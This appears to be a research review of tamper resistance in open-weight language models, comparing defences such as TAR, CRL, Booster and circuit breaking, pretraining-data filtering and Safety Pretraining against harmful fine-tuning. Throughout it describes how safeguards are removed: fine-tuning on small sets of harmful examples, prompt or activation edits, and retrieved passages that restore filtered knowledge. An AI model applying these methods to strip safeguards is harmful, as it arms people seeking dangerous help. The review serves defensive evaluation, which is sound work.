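TAR was first claimed to resist 5,000 training steps, but the revised paper claims hundreds. Similarly, a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best results in tests by outsiders are only several hundred.

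Their own recent benchmark compares defences using the same 0-to-1 harmfulness score as before. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR lowered the worst score after tampering by 0.12. It also lowered the model's score for general knowledge and reasoning from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack, partly because the model stopped following the answer format. Another defence, CRL, lowered the average harmfulness score after fine-tuning on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26. It made no difference against malicious attacks, after which models with and without CRL both averaged 0.85.

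Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three models, and none of the 21 defended models withstood all the attacks while staying useful. Two defences ruined the Llama models' general abilities, and those models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness after malicious attacks. Larger models were also vulnerable. After training on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, slightly higher than their 8-billion-parameter versions.

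Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. It was less effective on the Llama-3-8B base model, where the score fell from 0.56 to 0.41. No defence tested this way kept the score below 0.82 under the full-strength attack. These methods may therefore be worth using against accidents, such as a company fine-tuning on data that contains a few bad examples.

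The benchmark also shows that ordinary post-training, which usually includes safety training, gives models little lasting resistance to tampering. After malicious tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base model 0.84. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models averaged higher than their base models, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied.

### What "resistant" means when an attacker can spend more

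No defence built into a model's weights can stop an attacker with unlimited resources, who could train a new model without safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore exclude attackers who spend a large fraction of the original training cost, and Rosati and colleagues call a defence viable if it requires more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare this to a safe's rating, which might certify that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A claim that a model resists attack likewise means little unless it specifies the attacker's tools and budget.

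An attack of a few hundred or a few thousand steps is small. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run many more. Their longest attack, of 10,000 steps, took about 17 hours on two processors. At that speed, an attacker needs less than eight extra hours to overcome a defence that holds for 5,000 steps instead of 500.

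Steps are also a poor unit for comparing studies, because the number of examples per step varies. The 10,000-step attack used 16 examples per step, or 160,000 in all. Qi, Wei and colleagues ran several of their attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps with 64 examples per step, or 64,000 in all. The 10,000-step attack, which is newer, therefore had ten times as many steps but only two and a half times as many examples.

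Good data may be harder to get than computing time. WMDP and its associated datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that truly dangerous technical data would be even harder to assemble. That difficulty limits an attacker who wants to teach a model new expertise, but hardly limits one who only wants the model to stop refusing.

An attacker may not need to train the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that research on tamper resistance has focused too much on fine-tuning, because people who run their own copy of a model can change its prompts or internal activations with much less effort. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that defences against fine-tuning are themselves vulnerable to simple attacks.

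Developers of open-weight models have published little about how their models behave once the safeguards are removed. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), public disclosures did not suggest that the leading developers rigorously tested for this. Meta generally gave no numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities when it evaluated its Llama models. These findings date from July 2025, so they don't show whether developers have published tamper tests for open-weight models released in 2026.

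### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

TAR and RepNoise are meant to suppress something the model has already learned. Another approach is to keep the model from ever learning it, which also tests the view that pretraining outweighs all later training. If harmful fine-tuning works by reviving what the model learned in pretraining, it should be much less effective on a model whose pretraining data left out the relevant material.

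O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One was trained on the full dataset. For the others, the researchers removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In the last stage, they again removed every such document for one filtered model, but for another they kept those that a small classifier labelled acceptable. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, so any difference between them comes from what the data contained.

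The researchers first had to remove questions that could be answered without reading them. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions, and three other models could answer about a third of them correctly from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered models 34.7% and 33.9%, so the filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. When the models had to judge each answer separately, the filtered ones scored no better than chance. Filtering had little effect on general knowledge. In one comparison, the unfiltered model scored 45.7% on MMLU and a filtered one 44.7%.

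O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text like that removed by the filter. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, which the researchers estimate is more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that redirects a model's activations when it processes harmful text.

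This result agrees with the central idea of the pretraining view, that fine-tuning easily recovers what pretraining has taught. It also fits the finding by Huang and colleagues that models relearn a behaviour faster than they initially learn it. But it doesn't show that the amount of pretraining data makes later safety training weak. The attack used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining, and that ratio was the same for the unfiltered model. The filtered models were harder to attack because they had to learn the material instead of recalling it.

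This protection has limits. When a prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models could use it about as well as the unfiltered one, so a filtered model connected to a search engine might retrieve the information it lacks. Adding circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and a helpful passage at once. The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the last stage of pretraining. This had no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. All of the models were small by current standards, and none had been trained to act as assistants.

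Filtering used less than 1% of the computation for training, but each new version of the filter requires training another model from scratch, which took about 15,600 processor-hours in this case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that changes to pretraining data can build strong safeguards, but that such experiments are expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Several leading developers say they filter their pretraining data for harmful content, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none of them had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the results.

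### Teaching safety during pretraining

Harmful behaviour depends on a model's willingness to help with it as well as its knowledge of biology. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to change that willingness during pretraining. They reasoned that later safety training can't make a model unlearn harmful patterns, so the pretraining data should teach safe behaviour.

"Safety Pretraining" used a classifier trained on 10,000 labelled examples to filter 600 billion tokens of web text. Rather than discard all the harmful text, it had a language model rewrite much of it with explanations and context, which produced more than 100 billion tokens. The worst material became conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses, and educational articles about the moral questions involved. The paper also added a special tag near harmful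 passages, so that the model would learn to predict the tag when a text was becoming harmful. When the finished model writes, the software can choose words that make the tag less likely.

The resulting model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters. Harmful compliance fell from 38.8% to 8.4% with no loss on standard tests of ability, though the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. Maini and colleagues also report that when they taught a model the tag only during fine-tuning, the effect didn't survive further training on harmless data. This suggests that the stage at which a model learns something affects how long it lasts. But part of the tag's effect depends on the software that uses it to choose the model's words, and someone running a downloaded copy can leave that step out.

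A fall to 8.4% shows that pretraining can make a model safer, but not how easily an attacker could make it harmful again. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two assistants from the same project, one built on ordinary data and one on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful examples for 1,218 steps. The filtered versions were only slightly more resistant on average, and substantially more vulnerable to harmful examples placed in the prompt.

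That result counts against the simplest form of the pretraining view. If harmful web text supplied the behaviour that fine-tuning brings back, removing the text should have made the behaviour much harder to restore. However, 3,900 examples may be enough to teach almost any model to comply, whatever its pretraining data. An attack with ten or fifty examples might have shown a larger difference. The test also covered only filtering, not the rest of the SafeLM recipe, so it doesn't show whether training on more than 100 billion tokens of explanations and refusals would make safe behaviour last.

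The vulnerability to examples in the prompt is harder to explain. On the character view, a model that has read less harmful text should be less inclined to play a harmful character. Maini and colleagues suggest instead that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. Li and colleagues proposed a similar explanation in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), after finding that some toxic text in pretraining made toxicity easier to remove later. Both studies used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and both found that filtering sometimes made safety-trained models easier to attack through the prompt.

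If this explanation is right, it is also a problem for RepNoise, which tries to erase the information a model would need to recognise harmful text. Without that information, the model would have no basis for refusing only harmful requests.

Adding good examples may work better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues added descriptions of well-behaved AI to pretraining data, and the effect lasted through the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Harmful fine-tuning is a harder test, because its purpose is to reverse the good behaviour.

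### Ability and willingness

O'Brien and colleagues explain why their results differ from those for toxic text by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of the training documents, so a filter can remove most of them. A propensity, such as using toxic language or trying to comply with harmful requests, doesn't depend on particular facts, so a model can learn it from many kinds of text, including the examples an attacker supplies.

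A model also has to learn more to regain a removed ability than to regain a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Ten harmful examples can teach it to comply in general, because all ten show the same behaviour, but ten scientific papers teach it little beyond what they contain. An attacker trying to restore an ability therefore has to supply a large amount of specialised material.

The evidence for this distinction is still limited. The biology results come from one family of models and one subject, and the results for willingness come from two much smaller models. Circuit breaking made those two models harder to turn harmful, even though it acts after pretraining and targets willingness. But when Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a larger Llama model protected by the same method, the model complied with 84.8% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary assistant.

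Even if a filter successfully removes knowledge of dangerous biology, the model may still agree to requests for it and give useless answers. Its harmful compliance rate could then be high while the practical danger is low. Harassment and hate speech require only ordinary language, so a filter could not remove the ability to produce them without removing ordinary language too. For harms like these, no method has yet kept a useful model safe against determined fine-tuning.
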